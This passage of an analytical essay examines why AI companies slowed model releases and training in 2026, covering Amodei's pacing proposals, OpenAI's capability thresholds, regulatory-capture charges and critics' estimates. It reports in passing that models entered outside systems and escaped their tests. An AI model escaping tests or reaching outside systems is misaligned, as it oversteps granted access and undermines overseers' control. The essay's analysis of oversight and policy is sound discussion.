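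OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us".

Six days later Amodei published the second part of his essay. He asked Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and to let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has begun a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) says the wait could grow longer. Safety research is exempt.

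On the same day, OpenAI published a text signed by Altman and Greg Brockman. They proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if nobody could understand it. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. They also proposed that developers pass each capability threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards.

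OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. At the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people could still monitor the model. To start the scheme, OpenAI gave up a small advantage by publishing its own perplexity scores over time, which rivals would like to see. But the proposal specifies no threshold, timetable or enforcement body, and Tech Trenches makes the fair criticism that nobody could yet hold a company to it.

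### What Google, Meta and xAI did

In the summer Demis Hassabis proposed an industry regulator modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk praised the idea. But Google did not slow its releases. It launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay. In September a Google manager, Logan Kilpatrick, had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

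Mark Zuckerberg implied in mid-September that the industry did not need to slow down, but he also said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, a month after the Hugging Face break-in, and appears to have announced no delays. So far, Musk has supported pacing only in statements. All three companies signed the White House Accord.

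### Incidents, employees or outsiders?

There is strong evidence that the break-ins caused OpenAI's slowdowns. OpenAI paused work in August, within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, gave the attack as its reason, and used the time to tighten the kind of controls that had failed. The pauses were expensive, so OpenAI would have needed a serious reason to make them. The evidence is similar for Anthropic's August suspension, which covered the kind of tests its models had escaped from.

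OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all publicly reported that their models had entered outside systems, and all three reported delays. This is what one would expect if incidents were the main cause, but five companies are too few to prove much.

Anthropic's later delay of pretraining fits less well. Amodei wrote that it "was not due to any safety or security incidents" and that the company had acted proactively. The delay was mainly meant to prevent theft, whereas the summer's problem was agents escaping. However, it was also meant to improve alignment, and in September Amodei had urged every developer to act as though the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. The attack probably raised his standard for what was safe enough. Anthropic's own evidence that AI was speeding up its research may have mattered as much, since Amodei gave it as the first of his two reasons.

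The evidence that employees influenced these decisions is mixed. The petition came before most of the slowdowns, and Amodei adopted its title and linked to it in his essay. But its signatories wanted governments to act, so it matches his proposals for legislation much better than it matches any pause. He also signed it himself, which makes it weak evidence that staff persuaded him. Coxon resigned only four days before the essay came out, which may have affected when Amodei published it. But METR was already partly carrying out the plan, so the plan must have been older than the resignation.

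Private pressure from staff may have been stronger. Mills' sources describe long internal arguments over whether to release the newest models, and Anthropic's pause in general releases fits the more cautious side's position. But the executives could see the same test results as their staff and may have become cautious on their own. The Axios report came too late to cause the pretraining delay, which Anthropic had disclosed a month earlier.

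Outside advocates probably had their greatest influence on the design of the measures. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, had written about waiting periods, which it called "deployment lags", before Amodei proposed one. In August it published *How to pace the US frontier*, a plan that took the employees' petition as its starting point. METR had been asking for outside checks on developers since 2023. This does not show that Amodei took the ideas from either group, and a waiting period is simple enough that he could have thought of it independently. Campaigners for a pause have a weaker claim to influence, because he still rejects a pause.

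David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, may also have had some influence. On 13 September he answered Amodei and Altman by telling them to "go ahead". In his post, quoted in full in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that the two companies set the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. By late October Anthropic had delayed a training run without waiting for a law or for its rivals. In November Amodei presented such steps as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles", which reads like an answer to Sacks. This does not prove that Sacks's challenge caused the delay, but the challenge fits the delay in timing and content better than any protest does.

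### Rivals' example and commercial interest

The clearest effect of a rival's example is Altman's promise on embedded evaluators, which followed Amodei's within a day and matched it in substance. A rival's example can also reduce the competitive risk of slowing down. OpenAI had recently paused its own work when Anthropic delayed its training run, so Anthropic risked losing less ground to its closest competitor. It could still lose ground to Google, which kept releasing models.

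Sacks thinks slowing down is simply good business. A company whose model enables a damaging cyberattack could face enormous liability, and customers do not want products that behave unpredictably. These incentives explain some of what the companies did. Anthropic's model weights are among its most valuable property, so a delay to protect them from theft serves its shareholders as well as the public. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had about $131 billion on hand, so it could afford to wait.

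The commercial explanation is less convincing when critics use it to explain opposite situations. In September Karpf pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share listing, and other critics saw a market leader trying to lock in its lead. After the November essay, OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* suggested that Amodei wanted everyone to slow down because Google was catching up. A company that is falling behind would gain if its rivals slowed, but not by delaying its own next model.

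Commercial interest is a better explanation for what the companies did not give up than for the slowdown. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic went ahead with the listing while it delayed the training run. It postponed products that did not yet exist and limited the release of some new ones, but continued to sell the rest.

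### How job candidates might spread good practice

Amodei has a theory, which he calls the "Race to the Top", of how one company can change another without outside pressure. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of a responsible practice it was known for. When one accepts, Amodei asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He says that after a few candidates do so, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

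The idea is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce, and OpenAI's staff had already warned of losing colleagues to Anthropic. But Amodei doesn't name any practice that spread this way or any company that adopted one. Altman's pledge on evaluators can't be an example, because job candidates could hardly have brought the news to OpenAI and persuaded its leaders within a day.

Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects it may distort what other companies hear from applicants. Those who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is proud of, so a rival may overestimate how much researchers care about it. The theory also implies that bad examples could spread, because if a leading company weakens a promise and still attracts the best candidates, its rivals learn that they can do the same.

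Amodei admits that the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think raising every company to that standard is worth speeding them all up.

### Can anyone check the delay?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to begin. The 14-day wait has the same weakness, because Anthropic itself decides which research counts as making models safer and which counts as making them more capable.

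One reader of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, similarly wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would expose a fake delay now that Amodei had announced it so publicly. Coxon and the Axios sources had recently shown that staff would talk to the press, which gives the second reader some support. But leaks are an unreliable way to audit a training schedule. The METR researchers already inside the company could confirm the dates if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

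Anthropic probably did postpone something, since misleading investors in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus disclosed the delay on 26 October, before the listing, as a risk to revenue. On 30 November, Amodei presented it as an example of responsibility. He also gave more weight to alignment than the filing, which had mentioned protection from theft. Both purposes could be genuine, but the change makes the delay look more public-spirited than it first did.

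Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence about the essay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. Investors at least did not treat losing six weeks as serious.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. In September, Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of attempting it, and he accused Anthropic again after the November essay. According to OhmyNews, he said that Anthropic's lobbyists wanted to regulate models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, whereas today's frontier models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. He argued that this threshold would cover small companies that only adapt a free model. OhmyNews adds that such companies lack the money and staff to comply.

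If Sacks has described the proposal correctly, this is a strong objection to it, because a rule meant for a few frontier developers doesn't need a threshold so far below their models. Sacks was less certain about small companies, writing that they would "presumably" have to meet every requirement. Amodei's essay proposed a law only for companies at or near the frontier, so the lobbyists' text may be broader than what he says he wants. Anthropic's October draft bill, which would have overridden some state laws, had the same problem.

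Amodei answered two of the other complaints in November. Critics had said that he wanted regulation to replace companies' liability for harm. He wrote that it should not weaken existing liability, and that companies should not escape lawsuits just by complying with a new law. He also wrote that federal rules should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving the states free to go further in most areas. Others had asked why companies did not just behave responsibly on their own. He replied that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". This is sensible, but it applies equally to the voluntary measures he was announcing.

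Sacks also said METR was not independent because it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The ties are real, as Holden Karnofsky helped METR before he joined Anthropic. But METR's November findings were not especially convenient for Anthropic, since they supported the worry that AI was accelerating its own development. A law could address concerns about independence by having the government choose or license the evaluators.

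### The charge that it is too little

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project's response, calls the essay a step in the right direction but "not far enough", and estimates how long each measure would postpone dangerous AI. In its model, delaying the pretraining run by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true delay would be slightly longer.

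The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. It would then postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A 60-to-90-day wait would postpone them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. These are uncertain estimates from people who want a much longer slowdown, but they suggest that Amodei's "very substantial" six weeks would affect Anthropic's position in the race much more than when the danger arrives.

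The two sides disagree most about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks that one or two extra years could make a large difference, and that a careful American industry might be able to take them without losing its lead over China. Lifland's group thinks safety requires many years, far more than that lead allows. So the group wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and the United States to use the time to negotiate an agreement with China. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, the group would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

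Amodei opposes a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that companies can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on what other countries do. Mowshowitz has asked him whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everybody, and suspects he would not. If Mowshowitz is right, a treaty with China would remove Amodei's best-known reason for refusing to pause, but he would still refuse.
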